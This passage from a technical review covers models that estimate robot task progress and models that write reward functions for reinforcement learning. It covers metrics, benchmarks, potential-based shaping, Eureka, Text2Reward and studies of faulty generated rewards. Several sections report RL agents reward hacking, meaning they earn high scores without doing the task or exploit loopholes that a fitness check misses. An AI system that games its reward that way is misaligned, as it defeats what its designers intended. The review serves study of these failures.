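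In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) avoid written numbers, which they argue open models handle badly. Their score is the logarithm of the probability that the model answers "True" when asked whether the video so far completes the task. If that probability rises from 1% to 20%, the score rises from −4.6 to −1.6. They also tried using the probability of the instruction, which worked less well. They suspect this is because an apple in the video makes the word "apple" likely whether or not the robot has peeled it.

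Other programs show the model two moments from one recording and have it choose the one closer to the goal. Robo-Dopamine, a model trained for such comparisons, also estimates the size of the change, and a program combines these estimates into a running total. Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that errors can build up in this total.

Models that are fine-tuned (trained further) on robot recordings need progress labels. The easiest label to produce is elapsed time, which labels frame 30 of 100 as 0.3, but it is a good label only while the robot keeps advancing. Robometer learned from over a million recordings, using time labels and comparisons between recordings. RoboReward learned to grade whole episodes from 1 to 5.

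### Why a clock scores well

The usual metric is value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between a model's scores and the order of the frames. It is 1 if every frame scores higher than the one before, and −1 if every frame scores lower.

Suppose a robot carries a mug towards a shelf, drops it, and the mug rolls away. A person labels the robot's progress in five frames of the recording as 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The table compares three estimators, one of which uses only elapsed time and ignores the video.

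| Estimator | Scores | VOC | Rank correlation with labels | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| Perfect | 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Half the true progress | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.16 |

The clock gets the best possible VOC, while the perfect estimator gets a VOC close to 0. On a successful recording in which progress only rises, both would get 1, so VOC could not be used to distinguish them. The error against the labels shows that the clock is inaccurate here, but it is less informative when the robot succeeds. For example, if the labels were 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, the clock's error would be only 0.12.

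Researchers use the ROC-AUC to measure how well scores separate success from failure. It is the chance that a randomly chosen successful recording scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. The clock gives every recording a final score of 1, so its ROC-AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

Liang and colleagues included a clock in their tests. Its VOC was 1.000, higher than that of any model.

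### TOPReward and its 130 tasks

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, ManiRewardBench, from 653 recordings of four kinds of robot doing 130 tasks, which range from stacking cubes to pouring tea. Annotators marked when each subtask began and ended. The researchers tested progress estimates on 497 successful recordings, which cover 113 of the tasks.

| Method and model | VOC | Mean absolute error |
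|---|---|---|
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.942 | 0.126 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.864 | 0.194 |
| TOPReward, Molmo2-8B | 0.619 | 0.316 |
| GVL, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.316 | 0.392 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.858 | 0.160 |

With these open models, reading the probability works far better than asking for numbers. But the robot succeeds in all of these recordings, so a score that only tracked elapsed time would again have a VOC of 1. The program also rescales each recording's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which means that even a failed attempt reaches 1 at some point. An agent in training could not use the rescaled scores, because nobody knows the highest score until the episode ends.

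VOC does not show whether the model takes the instruction into account, so Chen and colleagues tested this separately. On 150 recordings, the average log-probability of "True" was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task, which correspond to probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. They also measured success detection on 279 recordings, 129 of them failures. TOPReward's ROC-AUC was 0.939 with the 8B model, compared with 0.930 for Robometer. However, the score in that test combined the rise in the model's preference for "True" over "False" with a separate yes-or-no question about the whole video, so it was not the progress estimate alone.

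The method is sensitive to formatting. When the researchers wrapped the same question in Qwen3-VL-8B's standard chat format, the model's average VOC fell from 0.945 to 0.500.

Liang and colleagues ran TOPReward with the same Qwen model on their own recordings and found a VOC of 0.379. In tasks with several attempts, its final score picked out the most complete attempt 38% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. They used a different implementation and a linear correlation instead of a rank correlation, and their robots were running learned policies, so it is unclear what caused the drop. The 0.942 is therefore not a reliable guide to the VOC on a new robot.

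### Setbacks

The benchmark that Liang and colleagues published in November 2026 has 1,117 videos of 52 tasks. Learned policies control the robots, so the failures are real. Annotators marked when the robot met each condition of the task and when a condition it had met no longer held. The researchers then checked whether each model's score moved in the right direction between moments one second apart. Progress changed in 17,381 of these one-second steps and fell in 1,702 of them, about one in ten.

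| Model | VOC | Share of real falls it detected | Share of its predicted falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0% | none predicted |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 26% | 18% |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.379 | 50% | 11% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.898 | 24% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, two moments | not measured | 36% | 33% |

TOPReward detects half of the falls, but mostly because its score goes down often. Its predicted falls are right about as often as random guesses. GPT-6.1 Sol predicts few falls when it sees the whole video and is usually right about them. When it compares two moments, it detects more of the falls but also raises more false alarms. The other six general-purpose models show the same trade-off.

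Some setbacks are much harder to detect than others. After the robot dropped an object or a release failed, general-purpose models predicted a fall in progress much more often than usual. After the robot put an object in the wrong place, they detected at most 35% of the falls in progress when comparing two moments and at most 6% when given the whole video, which is hardly more than their usual rate. A wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction. In one recording, the robot released a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5's progress score rose to full completion.

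Models' estimates also show setbacks that did not happen. The median model built for scoring robots estimated that progress fell in a quarter of the steps where it was rising.

The best models' final scores are much more reliable than their scores along the way. Liang and colleagues ranked all attempts by final score and kept the top tenth. All of the attempts selected by Robometer's scores were fully complete, as were 93% of those selected by RoboReward's, compared with 47% expected from a random selection. RoboReward is therefore a good filter for recordings, even though it misses nearly every setback. If it were used as a potential for shaping, it would often leave the agent's reward almost unchanged when the robot dropped something.

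### Recovery and look-alike scenes

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, October 2026) presented ReSTEP, a dataset of 3,156 episodes in which one type of robot either handles parcels or scans and stores medicine bottles. Every episode ends in success, but in 263 of them the robot first makes a mistake, such as closing its gripper on nothing, and then recovers.

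Annotators marked the stages of the task and the frames with errors, and a formula turned these marks into progress labels. The label rises in a straight line through each stage and falls during a mistake, but never faster than it was rising before. Suppose progress is at 0.5 and has been rising by 0.002 per frame when a 60-frame mistake begins. The label then falls to 0.38, whether a bottle slipped a little or landed on the floor. The labels show when progress reversed, but how far they fall is a convention. Wang and colleagues compare the order of a model's scores with these labels because VOC, which compares it with time, would penalize a model for correctly lowering its score during a mistake.

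The researchers' own model, REMORA, is designed for scenes that look alike at different stages. If an image could show progress of either 0.3 or 0.7, a model that outputs the average, 0.5, is wrong in both cases. REMORA keeps a memory of earlier frames, assigns probabilities to 201 levels of progress, and picks the peak closest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, this rule gave a mean absolute error of 0.033, while taking the median of the same probabilities gave 0.060. SARM, an earlier model that the researchers trained on the same labels, had an error of 0.035 and ordered the frames slightly better. On parcels, REMORA's error was 0.011 and SARM's was 0.018.

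These errors are small partly because the test is easy. Both models were trained on the same two tasks they were tested on, and mistakes make up only about 3% of the labeled bottle frames and less than 0.1% of the parcel frames. Only one parcel test episode contains a mistake. A model could miss every mistake in the parcel test set and still have a low average error, so these averages are weak evidence of how accurate the estimates are during setbacks.

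### A demonstration as a ruler

In *Yuheng*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that an instruction does not define a scale of progress. When a robot has to close a drawer, touching it could count as 20% or as 60%. Their November 2026 model, Yuheng, therefore receives a few frames from one successful demonstration, each labelled with a progress percentage. It gives each frame a weight for how strongly the current image matches it, then uses these weights to average the percentages. If the frames stand for 0, 25, 70 and 100%, and the model gives a weight of 0.3 to the second and 0.7 to the third, the estimate is 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 70 = 56.5%. When the researchers changed the middle percentage in the drawer task from 20% to 60%, the estimate at that moment rose from 20.3% to 59.9%.

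The test of Yuheng used 1,101 recordings of 90 tasks that were not in its training data. About 60% of the recordings end without success. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points and how often the final score fell in the correct third of the scale.

| Model | Error, successful | Error, unsuccessful | Final score in the right third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuheng-27B | 9.3 | 10.2 | 79% |
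| GPT-6-Astra | 9.4 | 14.1 | 81% |
| RoboReward-8B | 15.5 | 20.9 | 57% |
| Robometer-4B | 18.9 | 26.2 | 55% |

In one recording, the robot lifts a fork and drops it outside the intended box. The progress label falls from 70% to 0%. Yuheng's estimate falls from 68% to 3%, while Robometer's keeps rising, to 71%.

The comparison favors Yuheng in two ways. Yuheng and GPT-6-Astra saw the demonstration frames, which Robometer and RoboReward cannot take as input. The test labels also came from the same annotation procedure as Yuheng's training labels, although people checked and corrected the test labels. Retraining the 27B model with time labels gives a better-controlled comparison, and it raised the model's overall error from 9.8 to 24.6 points. But the retrained version saw only successful recordings, so the change in labels may not explain the whole increase.

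Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStep*, also consider a single score for a whole task hard to calibrate, and they do not use one. They use a vision-language model only to check whether the current step is complete, and a generated program supplies the rewards within each step. They evaluate this design mainly by training policies with it.

### Hidden views and reworded instructions

Models' progress estimates can be less accurate when a video shows too little of the task. Liang and colleagues paired 347 such videos with videos of the same attempts from a better angle. The poorer view made 24 of 26 models worse at telling rises in progress from falls. In one successful attempt, a robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer. Claude Opus 5.5's final score was 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera, which did not show the opener going in.

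Another 22 videos show nothing of the task. Six of the seven general-purpose models, when comparing two moments from these videos, answered that progress was rising in 55% to 99% of cases. The prompt allowed only "closer" or "further" as answers, with no option for "cannot tell".

Rewording the instruction can also change the score. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 robot recordings and 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions to measure how often a model gave the same recording a failing grade under one wording and a passing grade under another. When the paraphrases described the goal instead of the action, or the reverse, this happened for 61% of recordings with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 30% with GPT-5.1 and 9% with RoboReward-4B. The general-purpose models in this test are older than those in the November benchmarks.

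Poor wording can change which behavior is best when the score itself is the reward, but under potential-based shaping with one fixed wording, it can only slow learning.

### Order, bias and consistency

Judging by Wilt and Ruml's argument about greedy search, ranking states in the right order probably matters more than keeping the errors small. VOC measures order only along one path, but an agent has to choose between actions that lead to different states. Liu and colleagues tested something closer to this choice. They took pairs of frames from different attempts at the same task and checked whether each model put them in the right order, counting differences of up to 0.1 as ties. Yuheng-27B matched the labels for 74% of pairs, GPT-6-Astra for 73% and Robometer for 66%. All these frames came from recorded attempts, but an agent that is still exploring will reach states that no recording shows.

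The average errors in these studies are unsigned, so they don't show whether a model scores too high or too low. The closest measure of overestimates is Liang and colleagues' count of failed attempts that score like successes. They examined 34 failures in which the robot made the right motions without the right effect, or violated a condition such as the destination. The final score reached that of a typical success in 6% of these failures for GPT-6.1 Sol, 9% for Robometer and 56% for TOPReward. High scores for bad states harm Cheng and colleagues' method, while low scores for good states harm R-max. The closest evidence on underestimates is the rate of false falls.

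None of these measurements can show that a potential is admissible. An average error of 0.1 could come from estimates that are off by 1 in one state out of ten and exact in the rest. The labels also measure the share of the task completed rather than the optimal value V*, so even a model that matched them perfectly could give estimates below V* in some states.

No study here tests one-step consistency, the condition that a step never lowers the estimated remaining cost by more than the step's own cost. Wang and colleagues measure how abruptly the slope of the estimates changes, and Liang and colleagues check the direction of each change, but neither compares the size of a change with the cost of the step. Liang and colleagues also recommend checking whether a model's pairwise comparisons form cycles, but their metrics do not include this check. Such cycles would matter for bonuses that an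 agent can collect by going in loops.

There is almost no evidence on whether a model gives the same answer when an identical query is repeated. Liang and colleagues reran 18 recordings with identical input as a baseline for testing the effect of camera order. Changing which camera came first lowered agreement about direction by 10 to 49 percentage points compared with the rerun. A designer who queries the model twice per state, as Hounwanou and colleagues do, would need to know how much a single state's score varies, and 18 recordings are too few to establish that.

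## Training experiments that add differences of model scores to the task reward

Tests on recordings measure how accurate a model's progress estimates are, but only training can show whether they help an agent learn. Several teams have turned a model's judgments into a potential and trained agents with it. When such an agent learns faster, the cause may be the estimates or the shaping formula. An experiment can separate the two by changing how the reward uses the same scores, or by making the scores worse without changing the formula.

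Bhambri and colleagues tried an early version of this method in *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They had a language model write a plan for a simplified version of the task and derived the shaping reward from that plan.

### From ranked pictures to a potential

Müller and Kudenko call their 2026 system VLM-PBRS, short for potential-based reward shaping with a vision-language model. The agent first takes 10,000 steps without the model's help, while the program stores pictures of the scene. After that, the program does the following every 4,000 steps:

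1. Draw 20 pairs of stored pictures at random.
2. Show the model each pair along with the goal in words, such as "Open a drawer." The model describes what the pictures have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal. It then answers 0 if the first picture is nearer the goal, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no difference.
3. Train a network to give each picture a number r, so that 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) predicts how likely the model is to prefer the first picture to the second.
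4. Turn r into the potential 0.9/(1 + e^−r).
5. Recalculate the shaping reward of every stored step with the new potential, and go on training the agent.

A run of a million steps therefore needs about 5,000 comparisons. The agent learns with soft actor-critic, which reuses stored steps many times.

The last item on the list preserves the guarantee of policy invariance because the newest network scores both ends of every stored step, so the added terms cancel. The critic still has to adjust after each network update, since it learned its values under the old potential. Müller and Kudenko note that these frequent changes in the potential may hinder convergence.

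They define the potential as zero in final states, as Grześ's correction requires. In their tests, however, reaching the goal does not end the episode. The agent earns 1 for every step on which the object is in its goal position, and the episode runs for a fixed 500 steps in one environment and 280 in the other. The only final state is therefore the one in which time runs out, and the published pseudocode does not set the potential to zero there. This has little effect. Discounted to the start of the episode, the leftover potential is at most 0.9 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.006, in the longer episodes and 0.054 in the shorter ones. By comparison, an agent that moves the object to its goal in 50 steps and keeps it there for the rest of a long episode has a discounted return of about 60.

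### Results on seven robot tasks

The tests used four tasks from Meta-World, in which a simulated arm handles an object on a table, and three from Franka Kitchen, whose scene contains many other objects. Two small open models ranked the pictures, Ovis2 (16 billion parameters) for Meta-World and Qwen3-VL (8 billion) for Franka Kitchen. Müller and Kudenko trained each kind of agent five times per task and measured its discounted return under the task reward.

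| Task | Correct rankings | Learning compared with the task reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Open the microwave | 75.3% | Faster |
| Turn on the top burner | 70.2% | Faster |
| Switch on the stove light | 60.4% | Faster |
| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster, and faster than with a hand-written reward |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly faster |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly faster |

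With the task reward alone, runs that reached the goal by chance soon learned the best policy, but many others had a return of zero throughout training. With VLM-PBRS, all runs on the button and window tasks came close to the best policy within 200,000 steps. Progress in the kitchen was slower and less reliable.

Another group of agents received the task reward plus the raw score, as in RL-VLM-F. They used the same ranking method and the same kind of network, so the comparison mostly tests the effect of adding raw scores instead of differences. Raw scores worked about as well as differences on the window and microwave tasks, but they interfered with learning on the button, burner and light tasks.

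Müller and Kudenko attribute the harm to ranking errors that create wrong incentives. The incentive to stop just short of the goal is weaker here than in Door Key, because reaching the goal does not end the episode. A state with a score of 0.9 gives 0.9 per step, while the goal gives 1 plus its own score, so the best policy under the raw score still goes to the goal unless the goal's score is much too low. Some of the harm probably comes from agents that settle in a high-scoring state before they have ever reached the goal.

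The comparison with the task reward alone is less controlled, because agents with VLM-PBRS stored their last 200,000 steps, while agents with only the task reward stored up to a million. The smaller memory keeps the training data closer to the agent's current behavior, which may have helped or hurt.

### When the rankings are wrong

To measure the accuracies in the table, Müller and Kudenko took 100 pictures per task from expert runs and had the model compare every pair in both orders. A model that always gave the same answer would be right in 49.5% of cases. Ovis2 nearly did this, picking the second picture in 81% to 94% of comparisons. Since the program draws the pictures in random order, this bias favors no particular state, but it brings all the scores closer together, which makes the shaping rewards smaller.

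Ranking accuracy does not predict the gain across tasks. On the button task, rankings that were right 59% of the time were enough to beat a hand-written reward, but on the microwave task, where they were right 75% of the time, progress was slower. The tasks differ in difficulty, and accuracy was measured on expert runs, whereas the agent's early images mostly show failed attempts.

A controlled test on the door task gives clearer evidence. Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that used the true positions of the gripper and the door, and made it reverse a fixed share of its rankings. They trained 20 agents at each level of accuracy. More accurate rankings generally led to faster learning. Rankings that were usually wrong tended to slow early learning, but even with every ranking reversed, the agents eventually overtook those trained on the task reward alone.

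The invariance theorem explains why reversed rankings did not ruin the final policy, but not why they were better than no rankings. Müller and Kudenko suggest that any shaping may make the agent explore more, and their earlier work on starting values offers a possible mechanism. Because the potential is always positive, the agent receives a small penalty for standing still (0.0045 per step at a potential of 0.45), which makes untried actions look better. The smaller memory may also have contributed. Part of the gain on this task therefore does not depend on correct rankings. A random potential with the same memory size would be a better baseline for measuring what the model's judgments add.

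### Scores that replace the task reward

In a master's thesis, Lin (2025), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, also learns scores from a model's rankings and uses their differences. But the difference is the agent's main reward:

score(next state) − score(current state).

The formula contains neither the task reward nor γ, so the invariance theorem does not apply. For a learner that discounts, leaving out γ adds a small share of the raw score to the reward at each step. An agent that finishes gives up later shares, but its return keeps the last score, which equals the discounted total of the shares it would collect by staying in the last state forever, so it no longer loses reward by finishing. For example, one step from the goal, with a score of 0.9 there and 1 at the goal, waiting gives a reward of 0 and finishing gives 0.1. But the agent's goal is now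 whatever the model scores highest, and if that is a dead end, there is no task reward to correct it.

Lin found that without further adjustments to the rewards, both raw scores and differences led to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing the task. In most tasks Lin therefore subtracted a fixed penalty at every step. The size of the penalty mattered much less for differences than for raw scores.

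The main experiments used PPO with five runs per setting. Three of them used grid tasks with zero, one or two locked doors. The language model compared 2,500 to 6,000 pairs of consecutive states before training began.

| Model | Correct rankings, no door | One locked door | Two locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama-3 70B | 93% | 89% | 90% |
| Mixtral | 76% | 65% | 60% |
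| Llama-3 8B | 69% | 54% | 58% |

With rankings from GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B, agents that received score differences learned fastest and ended with the highest rewards. Agents that received the raw scores, rescaled to an average of zero, did worse in most cases. Both used the same scores, so the gap came from the formula. With Mixtral or Llama-3 8B, neither kind of agent learned the tasks with locked doors. On three simulated robot tasks, score differences worked as well as raw scores or slightly better when the model was strong, but raw scores sometimes worked better when it was weak.

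To make weak models more useful, Lin asks for the same ranking several times. If a share c of the answers prefers one state to another, the best-fitting difference between their scores is ln(c/(1 − c)). A four-to-one vote gives 1.39, a three-to-two vote gives 0.41, and an even split gives 0, so the reward is smaller where the model's answers are inconsistent.

Lin also tested artificial errors in the grid with two doors, making 60% of the rankings correct. Agents trained on single answers earned almost nothing, while agents trained on ten answers per pair came close to the best return. These errors were random and independent, so a majority of ten answers is right about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. Repeating the query doesn't help when a model makes the same mistake every time. But five answers per pair from Mixtral did speed up learning in two grid tasks and two robot tasks, so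 some of its errors must vary from query to query.

The thesis also applies the method to teams, with separate rankings from each agent's point of view. In one task, two agents must press two switches to open a door. With rankings from GPT-4o, they reached the best return within 250,000 steps, ahead of standard team methods, but with rankings from Llama-3.1 8B, they failed. In this version, an agent that stands still receives 0 even if a teammate has changed its score, so the differences no longer cancel. If an idle agent's score falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the agent receives no penalty, and it can then gain 0.2 by raising the score again.

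### A potential written as code

In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) keep a bonus for success and have GPT-4o write the potential as a program. Their system, PRM4RL, splits a task into subtasks such as "move to object" and "grasp object". The program uses the current state to determine which subtask the agent has reached, then returns the number of completed subtasks plus the completed fraction of the current one. The agent also receives the name of the current subtask, encoded as numbers.

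The subtask depends only on the state, so moving from one subtask to the next does not break the cancellation, whereas it does in Hounwanou and colleagues' algorithm. The cancellation is less certain at final states, because Zhang and colleagues repeat the proof for tasks that never end, and neither their formula nor their pseudocode sets the final potential to zero.

They print one generated program, for picking up an object and carrying it to a goal, and it has a fault at every stage:

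- While the gripper approaches the object, the potential stays at 0, because the program divides the current distance by itself.
- Before the grasp, the potential rises when the empty gripper moves up.
- Once the gripper lifts the object, the program divides the distance still to go by the distance covered so far. With the object 1 cm from its starting point and 20 cm from the goal, the potential falls from about 1 to −17.
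- On completion the potential drops to 1, although it was between 2 and 3 just before.

Correct shaping would leave the best policy unchanged even with this program, although lifting the object would lower the agent's reward by about 18 on that step. If the potential isn't set to zero in final states, the last fault could also change the best policy near the time limit. Suppose one step remains, the potential is 2.6, γ is 0.99, and success earns a bonus of 1. Waiting gives the agent 0.99 × 2.6 = 2.57, which is more than the 0.99 + 1 = 1.99 it gets for finishing. The printed program is only an illustration, and the programs used to produce the results may be better.

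Zhang and colleagues tested PRM4RL on ten tasks from Meta-World and five from ManiSkill, another robot simulator, with five runs each. On two difficult tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, PRM4RL succeeded almost every time. The comparison methods, which included rewards written by Text2Reward and rewards for completing subtasks, succeeded less than 15% of the time. The experiments did not include an agent trained on the success bonus alone, so they cannot measure how much shaping improves on the task reward.

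The experiments measure the effect of the formula. When agents received the progress score itself as reward, their success rate first rose and then fell, while the reward they collected kept growing. The program printed in the paper would encourage this, since it gives more than 2 per step just before completion and 1 per step afterwards. PRM4RL's lead over Text2Reward is harder to interpret, because PRM4RL also splits the task into subtasks and tells the agent which one it is on. Without this subtask information, PRM4RL learned more slowly but stayed ahead of Text2Reward.

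### Learning from recordings alone

Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, apply shaping in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and cannot explore. ChatGPT 5.0 receives a map of a maze and assigns every cell to one of K stages, in the order the agent should pass through them. A state in stage k at time t then has the potential

Φ = −(t/T) × (1/k),

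where T is the time limit. The program adds the shaping rewards to the recordings and trains implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline algorithm.

On two small grids, every method found the shortest route, and shaping only reduced the number of training rounds needed. Gu and colleagues then had the agent push a ball through two mazes. The table gives the results after 2,000 rounds.

| Method | Small maze, success | Average steps (limit 200) | Larger maze, success | Average steps (limit 500) |
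|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded episodes | 49% | 191 | 51% | 415 |
| IQL | 24% | 199 | 17% | 468 |
| IQL with shaping (STO-RL) | 68% | 195 | 55% | 381 |
| Imitation with the same stages | 21% | 198 | 58% | 407 |

Shaping clearly helps IQL. But in the small maze, average episode lengths differ by only about four steps, so many agents must reach the goal just before or just after the limit, and a slightly longer limit could change the success rates a lot. In the larger maze, an agent that imitates the recordings using the same stages succeeds about as often as STO-RL, so the model's plan may be useful there even without a potential. Each success rate is an average over 100 test episodes, and Gu and colleagues do not state how many times they repeated the training.

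The potential does not fully meet the conditions for policy invariance. Devlin and Kudenko's theorem allows a potential to change with time but requires the final potential to be zero. In the proof in the longer version of *STO-RL*, the final potential stays in the return. A failed episode in the small maze therefore has a return of about −0.45 if it ends in the first stage and −0.15 if it ends in the third. Reaching the goal on the last step gives a return of 0.30, so success still has a higher return than failure.

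The order can change when outcomes are random. Suppose the agent can end safely in the third stage or take a gamble that reaches the goal three times in ten and otherwise sends it back to the first stage. With the score differences added, the gamble returns −0.22 on average, so the agent should refuse it, although it should accept under the task reward alone. The potential also depends on time, which the networks do not receive as an input. Moving from the first stage to the second earns about 0.05 at step 20 and 0.25 at step 100, and the agent cannot tell the two cases apart.

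These flaws probably matter little in mazes with few gambles. The gain also occurred despite an error in ChatGPT's plan for the larger maze. The third of the plan's four stages is a dead-end corridor, which therefore gets a higher potential than the central cells on the way to the goal. An exploring agent might spend a lot of time in such a corridor, but an offline agent learns from the same recordings whatever the potential, so a wrong score cannot reduce its experience of the right route.

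### Advice in the value estimates

Wu's *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping* (2024) puts a language model's advice directly into the agent's value estimates and leaves the reward unchanged. Wiewiora proved that this is equivalent to shaping for an agent with a table of values, as long as the advice rates states and not individual actions. In a neural network, training gradually overwrites the advice, so the effect of wrong advice can fade. Because the reward is unchanged, the return contains no leftover potential from the final state.

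Wu tested Q-shaping in 20 environments and reported that it used experience about 17% more efficiently than the best competing method in each, and about 254% more efficiently than training with rewards written by language models. This implies that the written rewards did much worse than the best competing method, so the 17% figure is the better guide to what the advice added.

### Potentials from planning heuristics

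Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) tested reward shaping in classical planning, with estimates from an established method instead of a foundation model. In *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, they trained PPO on problems from nine domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. They compared nine training signals, using the same network and settings and three runs for each. One signal was a terminal reward equal to the number of goals the plan had achieved when it stopped. Another added potential-based shaping to this reward, with the negative of a planning heuristic as the potential.

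| Problems solved | Terminal reward | With heuristic potential |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 62.9% | 70.2% |
| Rovers | 56.4% | 60.7% |
| Spanner | 77.1% | 79.9% |
| Satellite | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| Ferry | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| Average of all nine domains | 40.4% | 41.6% |

The potential had the best average of the nine signals, but it beat the terminal reward by only 1.2 percentage points and did worse in four domains. It also often led to much longer solutions. One possible reason is that the potential is a heuristic with its sign flipped, so its values are negative, which at first rewards an agent for standing still (by 0.5 per step at an estimated distance of 50 and γ = 0.99).

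Shuhailo and colleagues do not name the heuristic, so its accuracy is unknown, and the small gain could come from a poor estimate or from the limits of shaping. Their terminal reward also gives partial credit, so a plan that achieves three of five goals earns 3. Without shaping, many of Müller and Kudenko's agents never received any task reward, so an estimate had far more room to help.

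## Training experiments with rewards that a model writes or hands out

When a language model writes the reward, its bonuses don't necessarily cancel over an episode, so no theorem guarantees that the agent's goal stays the same. Designers instead train agents on the model's reward program, measure how well those agents do the real task, and keep or revise the program based on the results.

### Writing, training and revising

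Two systems from 2023 established this approach, both using GPT-4. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, searched for a good reward as follows:

1. Give the model the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and a description of the task.
2. Ask for 16 reward programs, each of which must report its parts separately, such as a bonus for closeness and a penalty for spinning.
3. Train an agent on each program and score the resulting policy with a fitness measure F, such as the share of attempts that succeed.
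4. Show the model the program with the highest F, along with a record of how F and each part of the reward changed during training.
5. Ask for 16 revisions and repeat, for five rounds in total.

In an example from Ma and colleagues, a robot hand has to turn an object. The first program added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, which rewarded the hand for staying away from the object. A revision replaced this with a term that grows as the distance shrinks. When the model received only F, without the record of the reward's parts, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

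Eureka ran five separate searches for each of 29 simulated robot tasks, trying up to 400 reward programs per task. Its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gave the model a short description of the environment in the style of Python classes, plus useful functions and sometimes a worked example. The system then ran the generated reward code and returned any error messages to the model, which cut the share of faulty code from 10% to nearly zero. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, agents learned about as well as or better than they did with expert rewards. A person could improve a reward further by watching videos of the trained agent and describing what was wrong. On a block-stacking task, two rounds of this feedback raised one agent's success rate from zero to nearly 100%.

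### Selection as a safeguard

Eureka relies on F to keep the agent's goal correct. A program that rewards the wrong behaviour tends to produce a policy with a low F, so the search discards the program. The search also removes rewards that have the right goal but make learning too slow, which the invariance theorem cannot do. However, the theorem covers every policy, while the search tests only the policies that a few training runs produced. A reward can pass because the agent has not yet found its loophole, and the agent may find it with longer training.

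Ma and colleagues' reporting could hide such a decline. They score each run by its highest F among ten checkpoints, so a policy that reached 80% success and then fell to 10% as it learned to exploit the reward would count as 80%. They scored the human rewards the same way, so the comparison is fair in this respect, but it doesn't show whether good behaviour lasts.

Selection is also only as good as F, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge may not match what people want. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) have the model write the performance measures as well, so no human has to write F. Their system found policies comparable to Eureka's or better, although the average candidate failed and it needed several runs to find a good one. But if the same model writes the reward and the performance measures, a misunderstanding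 of the task can affect both.

The reward that does best in a short test early in training may be the wrong one to finish with. In *RHyVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copied a partly trained agent, trained each copy briefly on a different reward, and compared the copies on the same task measure. While the agent was weak, the ranking of the rewards was unstable or favoured one that gave easy early bonuses. Later in training, a reward closer to the real task ranked highest.

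### How generated rewards fail

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, examined the faults themselves. They used nine grid tasks, including Door Key, and four simulated robot tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs that added bonuses to the task reward, and agents trained with PPO. The programs had two common faults:

- **Reward flooding:** the program pays a bonus at every step, and the total drowns out the reward for finishing.
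- **Misread rules:** the program gets the environment wrong, for example by treating the action "turn left" as a movement to the left.

A rarer fault was a bonus too small to have any effect.

To repair a program, Wang and colleagues first trained an agent on it for 500 episodes. If the average reward was above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of attempts succeeded, the model received a warning about possible reward hacking. If the average reward was below 0.1 and fewer than 10% of attempts succeeded, it received a warning that the bonuses might be too weak. The model could revise its program up to three times before a full training run of 3,000 episodes. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

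| Task | Task reward only | First program | Revised program | Human-written bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Key, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key Corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Unlock Pickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| Lava Gap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four Rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Generated bonuses helped most where the agent almost never succeeded without them. In Lava Gap and Four Rooms, where the task reward alone worked better, the bonuses hurt performance, and revising them recovered only part of the loss.

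The first programs for Door Key varied greatly in quality. When Wang and colleagues trained five agents on each of five programs, the choice of program accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success (uncertainty range 66% to 100%). At least on this task, a program is therefore worth testing before relying on it.

### A faulty bonus, rewritten

One of the first programs for Door Key gave the agent a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for each step it held the key while the door was still closed. It also gave a small penalty late in the episode, which the following calculation leaves out. The agent succeeded in 29% of the 500 test episodes.

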